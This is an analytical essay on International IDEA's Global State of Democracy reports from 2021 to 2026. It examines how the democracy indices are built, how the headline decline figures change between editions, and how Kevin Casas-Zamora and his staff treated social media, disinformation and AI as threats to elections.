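# Kevin Casas-Zamora on AI and disinformation in the Global State of Democracy reports

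## What are the Global State of Democracy reports, and which words in them are Casas-Zamora's?

The Global State of Democracy (GSoD) reports survey the condition of democracy around the world. The International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance (International IDEA) publishes them. It is an intergovernmental organisation, founded in 1995 and based in Stockholm, with 35 member states. The first two reports came out in 2017 and 2019, and the series has been yearly since 2021. Each edition combines statistics from the institute's own dataset, the GSoD Indices, with commentary on recent events and recommendations for governments, election authorities and others.

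Kevin Casas-Zamora, a former Second Vice President of Costa Rica, has led International IDEA as Secretary-General since August 2019, according to his official biography, *Kevin Casas-Zamora*. The member states gave him a second five-year term in December 2023, and he still held the post in October 2026, when he visited Tirana for the talks described in the institute's *Democracy, Dialogue and EU integration*. He signed the preface of every edition from 2021 to 2024. Over those years the reports went from listing social media and disinformation among the causes of democratic decline to naming AI as a further threat, but his signature on the prefaces does not show that the whole change was his work.

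### How the Indices work

The GSoD Indices score countries on separate aspects of democracy for each year since 1975. International IDEA gathers little of the data itself. *The Global State of Democracy Indices* (Tufis and Hudson 2024) lists 165 indicators from 24 datasets for the 2024 version. Some are observations, such as infant mortality. Others are judgements, either by country experts who answer surveys or by researchers who read reports and grade countries against a fixed standard. According to International IDEA's *Frequently asked questions about the GSoD Indices*, about half of the indicators come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), an academic project that asks thousands of country experts to rate political institutions.

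Skaaning and Hudson (2026), in *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology*, combine indicators in stages. For freedom of expression, they use ten indicators, three of them from V-Dem. A statistical model treats the ten as imperfect measures of freedom of expression, which can't be observed directly, and estimates a single score from the pattern of agreement among them. The more they disagree, the wider the margin of error. A second model combines this score with those for freedom of the press, association and assembly, religion, and movement to produce Civil Liberties. A third combines Civil Liberties with access to justice, basic welfare and political equality to produce Rights.

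The institute calculates Representation differently at the last step, multiplying a score for how freely parties compete for power by a score for how many adults may vote. A country that scores 0.8 on competition but only 0.5 on suffrage gets 0.4, so competitive elections cannot make up for denying half the adults the vote.

Every score runs from 0 to 1. For most indices, 0 is the worst result of any country in any year of the dataset and 1 is the best, so a score of 0.65 places a country relative to the others and does not mean "65 per cent democratic". The institute combines scores only up to the top-level categories. It gives no overall democracy score, partly because it holds that countries can achieve popular control and political equality through different arrangements, and partly because policymakers need to know which part is failing.

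Because the reports give no overall score, their headline figures for "democratic decline" are counts of countries, which depend on what qualifies as a decline. The institute usually compares a country with itself five years earlier and records a decline only if the margins of error for the two years do not overlap. Those margins are fairly narrow, each covering about 68 per cent of the likely values, whereas social scientists more often use 95 per cent. International IDEA staff describe a change that passes this test as "almost certainly not due to measurement error" in *The Global State of Democracy 2024* (2024), which is a stronger claim than the margins alone support. If the errors in the two years were independent and equally large, a gap just big enough to pass would occur by chance about one time in six. The real risk is probably lower, because the scores for both years draw on many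 of the same sources and part of the error cancels out.

None of the 30 current indices measures disinformation or AI. The closest items in the dataset are three questions from *Freedom on the Net*, a survey by the American organisation Freedom House, which add the online information environment to the freedom of expression score.

### Erosion and backsliding

The earlier editions rely mainly on two terms, democratic erosion and democratic backsliding. In the 2021 report, International IDEA defined democratic erosion as a statistically significant decline in at least one aspect of a democracy. The definition covers both Canada's parliament becoming somewhat less effective and Brazil's fall on eight measures. Democratic backsliding is a more severe and deliberate kind of erosion, in which elected leaders gradually dismantle the checks on their own power and weaken civil liberties.

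International IDEA's *Global State of Democracy Report 2022* (2022) uses a numerical rule to identify backsliding. Staff averaged a democracy's scores for Checks on Government, Civil Liberties and Clean Elections, and classed it as backsliding if that average had fallen by more than 0.1. The rule as printed doesn't specify the period over which the fall is measured, though the report's chart of backsliding countries runs from 2016 to 2021.

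A country might score 0.70 on Checks on Government, 0.75 on Civil Liberties and 0.80 on Clean Elections, an average of 0.75. If five years later it scores 0.55, 0.62 and 0.75, its average has fallen by 0.11 to 0.64, so it is backsliding. If a neighbour starts from the same scores and only its Clean Elections score drops, from 0.80 to 0.55, its average falls by about 0.08 to about 0.67. The neighbour is not backsliding, even though its Clean Elections score fell further than any of the first country's scores, but it may still count as eroding.

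The rule measures how far a country has fallen and whether the damage is spread across the three areas. It does not test what caused the damage or whether anyone intended it, although "deliberate" is half of the definition. A country that met the threshold because of disinformation would look the same in the data as one that met it because a president packed the courts.

### The 2023 redesign

The 2022 rule did not last in that form. Until then the Indices had five top-level attributes: Representative Government, Fundamental Rights, Checks on Government, Impartial Administration and Participatory Engagement. For the 2023 edition the institute cut them to four categories:

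- Representation covers elections, suffrage, parties, parliament and local democracy.
- Rights covers civil liberties, access to justice, basic welfare and political equality.
- Rule of Law covers the courts, corruption, predictable enforcement and personal security.
- Participation covers civil society, civic engagement and voter turnout.

Checks on Government, one of the three terms in the backsliding average, is no longer a category. Parliament's oversight of the executive is now under Representation, and the independence of judges is under Rule of Law.

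Casas-Zamora wrote in the preface to International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2023* (2023) that the institute would stop classifying whole regimes and rank countries within each category, because a country can do well in one respect and badly in another. He wanted more attention to changes in countries' performance than to its level, and accepted that the result "tells a more complex story".

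It also makes the editions harder to compare.

| Edition | Theme | Data to end of | Countries | Main finding of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Democracy during the Covid-19 pandemic | 2020 | 165 | Moves towards authoritarianism outnumber moves towards democracy about three to one, for the fifth year running |
| 2022 | Renewing the social contract between citizens and governments | 2021 | 173 | 52 of 104 democracies eroding; seven countries backsliding |
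| 2023 | Institutions that check power | 2022 | 173 | More countries with net declines than net gains, for the sixth year running |
| 2024 | Public trust in elections | 2023 | 173 | 79 countries with net declines, 42 with net gains; eighth year running |

### Why the figures do not form one series

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be read as a single trend of steady worsening. The 2021 figure covers countries that changed from one type of regime to another, for instance from a democracy to a hybrid regime, which holds elections that the opposition has no realistic chance of winning. The 2022 figure of 52 covers only democracies, and includes any that had at least one significant decline. From 2023 the headline figure is based on net change in countries of every kind. Staff count the factors on which a country has improved over five years and subtract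 the number on which it has declined. The factors are the 17 measures just below the four categories.

The share of countries with at least one decline looks more stable, at nearly half in the 2022 report, half in the 2023 report and 47 per cent in the 2024 report. But the 2022 edition checked 16 measures and the later ones 17, and the sources also changed. Skaaning and Hudson record 46 new indicators for the 2023 edition alone. With that many measures, a country can also easily have at least one decline. In the 2024 report, 82 countries had declined on at least one factor and 52 had advanced on at least one, and a country can be in both groups.

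In the 2023 report, International IDEA described 2022 as the sixth consecutive year in which net declines outnumbered net improvements. In the 2024 report, it described 2023 as the eighth, although by the earlier count it should have been the seventh.

Counting back puts the start of the run in 2017 on the first account and in 2016 on the second. Both editions defined net change the same way, and the new edition added only one year of data, so the assessment of 2016 must have changed. The earlier report had treated 2016 as the last year of net improvement.

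The most likely cause is recalculation. According to Tufis and Hudson, the team rebuilt the Indices for the 2024 edition from the most recent version of each source dataset, rather than just adding a year to the old file. The new version also had seven extra indicators and a new index of economic equality. V-Dem's own past scores also change between releases. According to V-Dem's *Frequently Asked Questions*, experts may revise their earlier ratings, some leave and others join, and the statistical model then produces new estimates, so comparing scores across releases "can be misleading".

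A small revision would be enough to add the extra year. If 45 countries had net gains in 2016 and 44 had net losses, new estimates that moved two countries from gains to losses would turn the year negative, and the streak would start a year earlier. This explanation is an inference, since Skaaning and Hudson do not mention the extra year in their list of changes between versions. The later count fits it, however, because International IDEA's 2025 edition counted 2024 as the ninth year, one more than before. The starting year also depends on the measure used. When the 2024 report compares the shares of countries with an advance or a decline on at least one factor, declines begin to outnumber advances in 2017.

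Editions with different sources and counting rules all report more countries declining than improving, so the decline is not an artefact of those differences. But subtracting one edition's figure from another's does not give a reliable trend, because measuring a trend requires counting every year from a single version of the Indices.

### Who speaks where

Casas-Zamora signed the four prefaces, which are the parts of the reports one can quote as his without qualification. Guests wrote the forewords. S. Y. Quraishi, a former Chief Election Commissioner of India, wrote the one for 2021, and Michael Ignatieff, a historian and former rector of the Central European University, wrote the one for 2023. Guests may not agree with the institute on everything. Ignatieff, for example, recommended in his foreword that the next edition count universities among the institutions that restrain governments.

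Staff wrote the rest. The 2021 report's acknowledgements list Annika Silva-Leander as its author, with contributions from five colleagues, "under the supervision of" Casas-Zamora and Massimo Tommasoli. The 2022 acknowledgements credit the institute's Democracy Assessment team, with Casas-Zamora, Tommasoli and Seema Shah as supervisors. In both years the institute took sole responsibility for the content. The 2023 and 2024 editions carry a standard notice that their views do not necessarily represent those of International IDEA, its board or its council members.

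Casas-Zamora oversaw the 2021 and 2022 reports and, as head of the institute, presented all four to the public. He presumably did not strongly object to their main findings, but supervising a long report does not make every sentence in it his own opinion. The 2023 passage that names AI as a threat is in the staff-written introduction, so it is properly cited as the institute's text. The absence of AI from his preface that year does not show that he disagreed, because a preface of a page or two leaves most things out.

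The staff-written introduction to the 2024 report opens by describing an "age of radical uncertainty", with AI as one of the reasons, and cites an article that Casas-Zamora published that year. The idea evidently comes from him, but the sentence is his staff's paraphrase, so readers would need the article to confirm what he wrote about AI.

News reports need to be read more carefully than either. ABC News' *Democracy declined for 8th straight year around the globe, institute finds* opens with the claim that the misuse of AI in campaigns, among other things, had "driven" the worst decline in credible elections and parliamentary oversight in almost half a century. The story attributes this to the organisation. It also puts the number of countries in the study at 158, while the report has 173. Its two quotations from Casas-Zamora are nearly word for word from his preface, and neither mentions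 AI.

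## How did the 2021 and 2022 reports explain the effect of social media and disinformation?

In his preface to International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2021* (2021), Casas-Zamora treated social media as one of several causes of democratic decline. He wrote that forces such as "the polarization nurtured by social media and disinformation" and extreme economic inequality were tearing apart the political community on which democratic institutions rest. Citizens were also losing faith that institutions could solve their problems, and corruption was destroying trust. He also cited the rise of credible alternatives to democracy and the blunders of leading democracies, including the invasion of Iraq, the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the Trump presidency, and wrote that the pandemic had then made everything worse.

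He didn't rank these causes, and he conceded that some of them were "barely understood". In his wording, social media and disinformation contribute to the decline indirectly, by nurturing polarization that divides the community and leaves it unable to sustain its institutions. The word "nurtured" leaves open whether the polarization already existed. Later in the preface he urged democracies to use digital tools to increase participation, transparency and accountability, so he was not objecting to technology as such.

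International IDEA's press release *Democracy faces perfect storm as the world becomes more authoritarian* (2021) quotes Casas-Zamora on the appeal of populist leaders and the need for democracies to be bold. It attributes its warning of a "grave and looming threat of disinformation" to the institute rather than to him.

### From engagement to distrust

The preface does not explain how social media feeds polarization. Staff gave an explanation in Box 9 of the report, under the heading "Disinformation as a defining vulnerability of democracy". They used "disinformation" broadly, for any inauthentic manipulation of public opinion online, so a network of fake accounts that made a fringe view look popular would qualify even if every post were true. Their argument has five steps:

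1. Platforms favour content that keeps users engaged, because engagement yields data about users' behaviour, and companies use the data to target advertising.
2. In politics, confrontation engages people more than compromise does. So does affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other side as people rather than disagreement with its policies.
3. Populist, nativist, illiberal and authoritarian leaders thrive in these conditions, and ideas from the fringe move to the centre of debate.
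4. Their democratic opponents need to be online too, because voters increasingly get their news there, and some of them adopt the same confrontational style to be heard.
5. Disinformation damages beliefs that most citizens share and that hold the political system together, such as the belief that officials count votes honestly.

Suppose one candidate posts a compromise on pensions, and a rival falsely posts that the first candidate's party is robbing the elderly. The accusation draws replies from people who are angry at the first candidate and from people who are angry at the lie. A platform that promotes posts with more replies will show the accusation to more users, and both candidates will learn that accusations get more attention than compromises.

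Staff took the idea behind the fifth step from a 2018 paper by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security specialist Bruce Schneier. An election settles who governs only if the losers accept the count, and they have little reason to if they think it was dishonest. A false story may lose a candidate votes, but one about the count can discredit the result whoever wins.

Box 9 cites the campaigns against the vote counts in the United States and Peru. Donald Trump claimed without evidence that fraud had cost him the 2020 election, and a crowd stormed the Capitol in January 2021. Keiko Fujimori lost Peru's 2021 presidential election to Pedro Castillo and alleged fraud in his favour. International IDEA considered both elections largely free and fair, but concluded that disinformation had significantly damaged trust in elections.

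These cases illustrate the fifth step better than the other four. In each, a losing presidential candidate made the false claim, and such a candidate can reach the public without help from a ranking system. In the report's chapter on elections, staff described both disputes without mentioning platforms. They suggested that such claims also spread when politicians copy one another. According to the report's key findings, Trump's allegations had effects in Brazil, Mexico, Myanmar and Peru, and Myanmar's army used similar claims to justify its coup in February 2021. Social media may well have carried the allegations further, but the examples don't show how much damage that added.

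The references are also sparse at this point. The paragraph on engagement has one endnote, for the statement that nearly 80 per cent of people in Indonesia, Nigeria and Peru, among other countries, use a smartphone as their main device for news. This doesn't show who selects their news, since they can read a newspaper's website on a phone. The box cites no source for the claims that confrontation engages people most and that illiberal leaders gain from it, so support for them has to come from independent research.

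### Disinformation among the other drivers

Staff gave disinformation a smaller part when they set out to explain democratic decline as a whole. Box 1 lists five drivers:

- illiberal and populist parties in government, which staff call a key factor
- polarization, together with low public support for democracy
- economic crises
- imitation of other countries that are becoming less democratic
- the difficulty of balancing free expression with public safety, "as well as the scourge of disinformation"

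The reports say only that the last of the five drivers "can further" decline. It is the only driver without an endnote, and half of the passage about it concerns governments' difficulty in regulating speech rather than disinformation itself. The reports also mention false information under polarization, but there they blame political parties that spread it in their campaigns.

So the heading of Box 9 is stronger than the institute's general explanation supports. The two boxes are compatible if disinformation mainly worsens a decline that has other causes, which is also the most natural reading of "nurtured" in the preface.

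In its section on Media Integrity, the index of how free and varied a country's media are, International IDEA also described how economic pressure weakened the media. Traditional media were losing advertising revenue and competing with free online outlets, while social media increasingly determined which subjects people discussed. Together with concentrated ownership and the spread of disinformation, this made many outlets unsustainable and reduced public trust in them, and governments find weak, distrusted media easier to repress. By 2020, more countries had been declining than improving on this index for eight years. But the index measures government control and diversity of opinion, so its fall cannot show how much social media contributed. Some of the report's examples involve old-fashioned repression, such as the police raid on Nicaragua's last critical printed newspaper.

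### Laws against disinformation

Efforts to stop disinformation can also damage democracy. In Box 8, staff reported that 90 countries, or 55 per cent of those they monitored, had restricted freedom of expression during the pandemic, often on the grounds that they were fighting false information about the virus. Thirty-eight countries used new laws or orders to make such disinformation a crime, and 18 used existing laws. It was punishable by prison in 38 countries. The new laws were permanent in at least ten countries.

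The penalties could be severe. In Botswana, people faced up to five years in prison or a fine of 10,000 US dollars for intending to deceive the public about Covid-19 or the government's response to it. Hungary also set a maximum sentence of five years, and the Philippines had the highest fines, at 20,000 dollars. In Côte d'Ivoire, the authorities justified arrests of opposition politicians before the 2020 election by accusing them of spreading "fake news" about the virus.

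The figure of 90 covers all kinds of restrictions, not only laws on disinformation, and it overstates the harm to democracies. According to International IDEA, most of the worrying developments took place in countries that were already undemocratic, though 15 democracies also had them.

Governments therefore face a dilemma, because ignoring disinformation risks the loss of trust described in Box 9, while punishing it requires them to decide which statements are false. Leaders who want to silence critics have the most use for that power. The GSoD Indices are better at detecting the harm from punishment than the harm from disinformation, because they do not measure disinformation, while jailing people for their posts can lower a country's freedom of expression score.

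### The proposed remedies

Staff accepted that political disinformation "will never disappear" and proposed to address the conditions that help it spread. They wanted to start with campaign finance, by regulating how parties and candidates pay for disinformation. Only 13 per cent of countries limited spending on online advertising in election campaigns. Their model for disclosure was Lithuania, which requires political advertisements to be labelled and to name their source of funding.

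The reports also called for politicians and the media to behave differently. Before the Dutch election of March 2021, 11 of the 13 parties in parliament signed a code of conduct with Facebook, Google, Snapchat and TikTok. The signatories promised to be open about political advertising and not to spread misleading content. International IDEA helped negotiate the code and recommended it to others, but gave no evidence of its effect.

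Two further remedies were open government, meaning that authorities publish reliable information promptly, and media literacy, meaning that citizens learn to judge what they read. The report's examples from the pandemic include Taiwan's government answering rumours with cartoons and an animal mascot, and South Africa setting up a hotline for reporting false information.

Almost none of these measures requires an official to rule on what is true, which is an advantage, but they do almost nothing about the first step of the Box 9 argument. Campaign finance rules do not cover a false claim that spreads through unpaid sharing by users, and a code of conduct depends on the losing candidate keeping a promise when breaking it is most tempting. The recommendation that comes closest to addressing this step is for governments to demand transparency from platforms, fair procedures for users and checks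 on human rights risks, but a platform could meet all three demands and still promote whatever provokes the most reaction.

### What changed in 2022

In his preface to International IDEA's 2022 report, Casas-Zamora did not mention social media, disinformation or AI. He built the preface around the social contract, the implicit agreement by which citizens consent to be governed in return for certain goods. He argued that democracies were finding it harder to provide those goods and that public faith in democracy was falling as a result. He kept the part of his 2021 explanation about citizens losing faith in institutions but left out the part about social media. His choice of theme is enough to explain the omission, and nothing in the preface suggests that he had changed his mind.

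In his statement at the launch on 30 November, *Never before has there been such urgency for democracies to respond*, Casas-Zamora (2022) mentioned the internet once. He listed "increased restrictions on online freedoms" among the problems facing democracies, along with corruption, bolder autocrats, the rise of the extreme right and the undermining of credible election results. He was concerned that governments restrict the internet, the same danger that Box 8 described a year earlier. He did not say what was undermining the election results. Staff came closer to explaining this in the report's introduction, where they blamed "post-truth narratives" for endangering the legitimacy of credible elections.

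In the 2022 report, staff dealt with disinformation mainly in the regional chapters. They listed it among the rising threats in the Americas and among Russia's means of interference in Europe. The fullest account is in the chapter on Asia and the Pacific, a region where at least 15 countries had passed measures since 2018 that restricted expression, especially online. Staff wrote that many of these countries had "the worst of both worlds", because governments suppressed criticism while disinformation that served the elite spread freely. The two sides of the 2021 dilemma can therefore occur together.

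The Philippines was the main example. Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos Jr. won the presidency in 2022 with Sara Duterte as his running mate. According to International IDEA, a well-funded social media campaign by their supporters whitewashed the record of his father, a former dictator, and vilified their critics. The outgoing president, Rodrigo Duterte, had already weakened the independent press by harassing it in the courts. Staff took the case as proof that such campaigns have "clear-cut effects on democratic outcomes". The case does not prove this, because they did not estimate how many votes the campaign changed, and Marcos might have won without it. The Philippines had set the highest fines in 2020, but those were for falsehoods about Covid-19, so the case does not test whether punishment works either.

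Staff recommended that Asian governments repeal laws that restrict expression in the name of fighting disinformation. For all regions, they recommended rules on online content that prevent hate speech and incitement without being too restrictive or so costly that only the largest companies can comply.

### Technology as a help to democracy

Both reports also give examples of the digital participation that Casas-Zamora called for in 2021. In Mongolia, citizens used an app to vote on infrastructure projects during the pandemic. In Colombia, an app for reporting unfinished or overpriced public works had identified 83 projects worth almost 500 million dollars by the end of 2015, and users' reports helped to start criminal proceedings. Colombia's example is stronger because it shows a result beyond the number of participants. Staff also recorded failures. Germany's Pirate Party let members debate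 and rank policies online, but the system caused serious divisions, and a few "super voters" gained much of the influence because other members had delegated their votes to them.

The 2022 report gave an example from Iraq, where protesters had filled the streets in October 2019 and confidence in the political system was among the lowest in the region. Before the October 2021 election, the Rewaq Baghdad Center, a think tank, launched an app that let voters talk to candidates. International IDEA called it the first of its kind in the country and said that more than 100,000 users had benefited. That figure shows considerable reach, but not whether candidates replied or whether anyone's trust increased. The established parties remained dominant after the election.

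Kenya's 2022 election is more directly relevant to disputed vote counts. The electoral commission put results on a public website and agreed with media companies that they could announce the figures from polling stations. Citizens who doubt the total can check it, which helps rebut false claims without punishing anyone for making them. The result was still disputed, because the commission split publicly over whether it was valid.

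The institute did not connect AI with disinformation in either edition. Staff named AI once in the main text of the 2021 report, listing it with cryptocurrencies, blockchain and big-data analytics as technologies that open new ways to commit corruption and make political donations harder to trace. They also described China's use of facial recognition to track Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The 2022 report does not mention AI. Platforms use AI to predict which posts will engage people, but staff did not mention this in Box 9, where they were concerned with what platforms choose to promote.

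## When did AI enter the reports, and what do they say it does?

International IDEA first listed AI as a general threat in its 2023 report, which came out about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the introduction, staff named climate change, migration, war, political violence and inequality as problems facing the world, then added "a completely new set of multipronged threats" from the growing normalization of AI. They did not describe these threats there, cite a source for them or explain how they would harm a democracy. "Completely new" overstates the change, since in 2021 staff had already linked AI to corruption and to China's surveillance of Uighurs.

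In his preface to International IDEA's 2023 report, Casas-Zamora explained the report's method. He introduced the new rankings by category and the Democracy Tracker, a running record of political events in 173 countries that supplements the yearly scores. He did not mention AI, disinformation or social media. But he had already spoken about AI on 25 May 2023, when he delivered the institute's *Statement at the Global Digital Compact informal consultation* (2023) at the United Nations in New York, in a session on AI and other emerging technologies.

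### Countervailing institutions

The 2023 report was about countervailing institutions, the bodies and movements that stop power from concentrating and make decision makers heed what the public wants. Staff sorted them into formal institutions, such as parliaments, courts and elections; independent watchdogs, such as electoral management bodies, anti-corruption commissions and independent media; and informal ones, such as civil society groups, trade unions and protests. In India, for example, farmers protested for a year against new rules on the sale and storage of crops, until the government gave in. Staff argued that such institutions were making up for some of the weakness of parliaments and elections.

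Casas-Zamora made the same argument in the institute's press release, *Bedrocks of democracy under threat across the globe* (2023). He said legislatures and other formal institutions were weakening, but he saw hope in "more informal checks and balances, from journalists to election organizers and anti-corruption commissioners". He used "informal" more loosely than his staff, who classed all three examples as independent watchdogs. He expected these watchdogs to fight "authoritarian and populist trends", and he did not mention technology.

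In the chapter on Europe, staff did connect countervailing institutions with AI. International IDEA praised Europe's privacy watchdogs for warning that ChatGPT might infringe data privacy and spread misinformation. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked the chatbot over a possible conflict with EU privacy rules. The case shows that a watchdog can restrain an AI company, but it has little to do with elections or democratic decline. Staff suggested that such developments could affect countries' scores for Personal Integrity and Security, an odd choice because that index is mainly about political violence.

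None of the 2023 recommendations mentions AI, which was probably a late addition to a report about something else. Staff urged governments to align their free expression laws with human rights standards and called for digital literacy. In the Americas, they wanted legislatures and electoral management bodies to guard against disinformation during elections while protecting free speech. These measures might help against false material made with AI, but staff did not propose them for that purpose.

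The same edition has firmer evidence about governments' use of technology. It records 187 internet shutdowns in 35 countries in 2022, and surveillance scandals involving journalists and opposition politicians in Greece, Hungary, Poland and Spain.

### The 2024 argument about perceptions

Casas-Zamora returned to disinformation in his 2024 preface, when the report's theme was public trust in elections. *Preface* (Casas-Zamora, 2024) called the relation between the quality of elections and a smooth transfer of power "a two-way street". Disinformation and polarization, among other pressures, make it easier for defeated parties and candidates to reject results without good reason. These rejections, often vitriolic, make the public doubt elections even more.

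The two effects can reinforce each other. Suppose a fifth of voters already believe that officials tamper with ballots. A candidate who loses narrowly can claim fraud and count on their support, and months of such claims may persuade others. If a third of voters are suspicious by the next election, the next loser has even more to gain from refusing to concede. Staff wrote in 2021 that false stories about the count can discredit a result whoever wins. Casas-Zamora makes a similar point under his own name in the 2024 preface and adds that losers have an incentive to reject the result.

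He concluded that "a failure of perception is as serious as a failure of substance", because democracy works only if people believe in it. The United States is his staff's best example of a failure of perception. International IDEA judged that American officials run elections well and report the votes accurately, but only 47 per cent of Americans in its survey called the 2020 election free and fair. In 11 of the 19 countries surveyed, fewer than half of respondents called their own country's latest election free and fair.

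Taken literally, though, "as serious" goes too far. Voters who trust a rigged election have still lost the power to dismiss their government. If people distrust a count because it is dishonest, better communication is the wrong remedy. Staff avoided this problem in their recommendations by setting two goals, high integrity and high public confidence, and saying that countries need different approaches depending on which they lack. The preface makes most sense as a claim that honest elections are not enough by themselves.

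### How well the data fit the argument

For the 2024 report, staff compiled a dataset of 221 national elections in 159 countries between May 2020 and April 2024. A losing candidate or party publicly rejected the result in 19.5 per cent of them. The same share of elections led to a court challenge, and opposition parties boycotted or called for a boycott in 11.3 per cent. Refusing to concede is evidently common, but four years of data are too few to establish that it is a "growing phenomenon", as Casas-Zamora called it. The report does track unrest over a longer period, and the share of elections followed by riots or protests rose from 3.8 per cent in 1975 to 27.6 per cent in 2023.

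The same data complicate his emphasis on losers who reject results "spuriously". Experts' typical ratings were lower for disputed elections than for undisputed ones on every aspect of quality that staff compared, and International IDEA concluded that disputes probably reflect real problems with the elections. Of the 43 elections challenged in court, 26 involved complaints about the voting and 26 about the count; some involved both. If most disputes have a real basis, disinformation is mainly needed to explain the others, such as the attacks on Brazil's electronic voting machines, for which no case of fraud in the count has been proven.

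Staff wrote that there is "little systematic data" on how severely disinformation affects voters, and they asked researchers to study it. For the other half of the argument, that disputes create doubt, they cited a 2023 study by Rossini, Mont'Alverne and Kalogeropoulos, who found that Brazilians exposed to allegations of voter fraud trusted elections less. The allegations may have caused the mistrust, but people who already distrusted elections may also have been more likely to encounter or seek them out.

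### AI in the body of the 2024 report

Casas-Zamora didn't name AI in his preface, but his staff did in several parts of the report, with very different degrees of confidence. They made their boldest claim in the introduction. After listing AI among the marks of an age of radical uncertainty, they described climate change and generative AI as new problems that threaten "both our shared reality and our very existence". Presumably they meant that AI threatens our shared reality and climate change our existence, but they didn't separate the two or cite a source. In the chapter on global trends, they were more cautious and wrote only of "the potential uses of generative AI in campaigns". In the chapter on disputed elections, they listed the "unregulated use and misuse" of AI among new risks to elections, along with cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and fake observation missions.

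The fullest account is in a box on digital repression. International IDEA described three dangers there:

- **Deceptive content.** Generative AI could disrupt elections with false material, a capacity that staff called "for now theoretical".
- **Ranking.** AI systems already decide how social media platforms order posts. Staff wrote that these systems harm freedom of expression and access to information during elections, and that civil society and researchers cannot hold them to account.
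- **Repression.** AI makes surveillance more intrusive and censorship more efficient, and it puts both within reach of more authoritarian governments.

The phrase "for now theoretical" is hard to reconcile with the threat to shared reality described in the same report's introduction, unless the introduction was looking ahead. The phrase is also more informative, because it shows that in 2024 staff did not regard AI-made deception as an established cause of electoral harm.

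In the passage on ranking, staff linked platforms to AI, which they had not done in their 2021 account. They treated the harm from ranking as already present but did not estimate its extent, which is difficult to know if outsiders cannot examine the algorithms.

Repression is the danger with the clearest mechanism. AI strengthens governments that already want to silence voters, and it does so without misleading them. Human censors can check only a limited number of posts a day, while software can screen millions, too many for people to review its decisions. This harm, like arrests over posts, would show up more readily in the GSoD Indices than the effect of a fake video.

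Staff named no benefit of AI for democracy, though they credited online platforms with letting individuals reach audiences around the world. The closest example is a WhatsApp chatbot that Mexico's electoral authority and Facebook set up to answer voters' questions and let them report false election news. Staff did not say whether the chatbot uses AI.

### The 2024 remedies

In the box on digital repression, staff called for safeguards for AI, protection from invasive surveillance, more accountable platforms and revised data protection rules. They found few laws to recommend as models, and gave as examples the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act, Brazil's civil rights framework for the internet, and Canada's Digital Charter. They did not explain which provisions would address which danger.

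Institute staff gave more detail about a code of conduct for the 2024 European Parliament elections, which all ten pan-European parties signed on 9 April 2024. The parties made 14 commitments, including openness about their use of new technologies, and staff called the code's emphasis on the risks of AI "timely and important". The institute had drafted the code and negotiated it with the parties and the European Commission, so staff were praising the institute's own work. The code encourages parties to accept independent observation of their compliance and to review their conduct after the election, but staff reported no results from either.

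AI does not appear in the report's seven final recommendations. Three are that electoral management bodies should find out what voters worry about, explain how voting and counting work, and introduce reforms carefully. The other four are for other institutions, international bodies, election observers and researchers, and include consequences for people who make baseless accusations against elections, and more research on disinformation. The advice to electoral management bodies follows from the finding that disputes centre on the voting and the count, where these bodies can act directly. They have no comparable control over how platforms rank posts or what campaigns make with generative AI.

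The 2021 dilemma over free expression also came up again. Brazil's electoral court worked with Google, TikTok and WhatsApp to spread verified information before the 2022 election. It also had content linked to disinformation taken down, which critics said threatened freedom of expression.

### From "added to" to "driven by"

International IDEA launched the report on 17 September 2024 with a press release, *Credibility of elections under threat worldwide*. The Associated Press covered it the same day in the story that ABC News carried. AI's role grew from the report to the press release, and again in the AP story.

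| Text | Pressures named | Their effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preface by Casas-Zamora | Disinformation and polarization, "among other variables" | They give losers more room to reject results |
| Staff-written chapter on global trends | Foreign interference, disinformation and "potential uses" of generative AI | They affect elections as part of a wider uncertainty |
| Press release | Foreign interference, disinformation and the "use" of AI | They "have added to electoral challenges" |
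| Associated Press story | Government intimidation, foreign interference, disinformation and the "misuse" of AI | The decline was "driven by" them |

The press office dropped the word "potential", so a possible use of AI became an actual one. It also placed the sentence directly after the finding that 2023 was the worst year on record for elections and parliamentary oversight. The release links that record to government intimidation and electoral irregularities and mentions AI only as an added difficulty, but a hurried reader could easily think AI was one of the causes.

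The Associated Press did so in its opening sentence, which listed intimidation and AI together as causes, left out the irregularities and changed "use" to "misuse". Later, the same story more mildly describes interference, disinformation and the use of AI only as threats that were present. Daily Sabah kept the institute's meaning and reported that these threats "added to challenges".

The wording "driven by" treats causes that the data measure and causes that they don't as equally established. In 39 countries, the score for Credible Elections fell significantly between 2018 and 2023. Government intimidation increased in 38 of them and irregularities in 33, while electoral management bodies lost autonomy in 30 and capacity in 29. International IDEA stated that these data do not cover the level of disinformation around elections. They also contain no measure of AI.

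### What Casas-Zamora said at the launches

None of the stronger wording comes from Casas-Zamora. His quotation in the 2024 press release draws on the preface and is about the importance of elections. On the day of the launch, ABS-CBN's *Disputed elections becoming a global phenomenon* (2024) carried an interview he gave to the news agency AFP. He said that problems familiar from young democracies were now affecting very old ones, that much of the American electorate did not find elections credible, and that people increasingly saw political violence as legitimate. He added that efforts to sow doubt about sound elections were not confined to the United States, and also discussed Venezuela and Russia.

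The AFP story does not mention AI or disinformation, although efforts to cast doubt on a sound election often involve disinformation. The omission is weak evidence about Casas-Zamora's priorities, because a news agency prints only a few lines of an interview.

He gave the opening remarks at the 2023 launch, according to the agenda in International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2023 Global Launch Event* (2023). The institute streamed both launches on YouTube but does not appear to have published a transcript of either, so only the recordings could show whether he raised AI.

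### The 2025 and 2026 editions

Casas-Zamora came closer to naming AI in his preface to International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) than in those of 2021 to 2024. He listed "the insertion of ever more powerful algorithms into ever more parts of life" among the changes that make the future uncertain, along with growing economic inequality, the rupture of the international order and the spread of polarized politics. "Algorithms" could cover both generative AI and the systems that rank posts, and he did not say which he meant.

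Casas-Zamora wrote that these changes are so far "aggravating, not transforming" democracy's long-standing struggles, citing the fact that 81 per cent of all indicators across all countries had not changed. This supports "not transforming" fairly well, because a technology that had transformed democracy in a few years should have changed more of the scores. But the figure does not support "aggravating", because unchanged scores show no harm, and where scores did fall, it does not show how much of the decline was due to algorithms rather than inequality or polarization.

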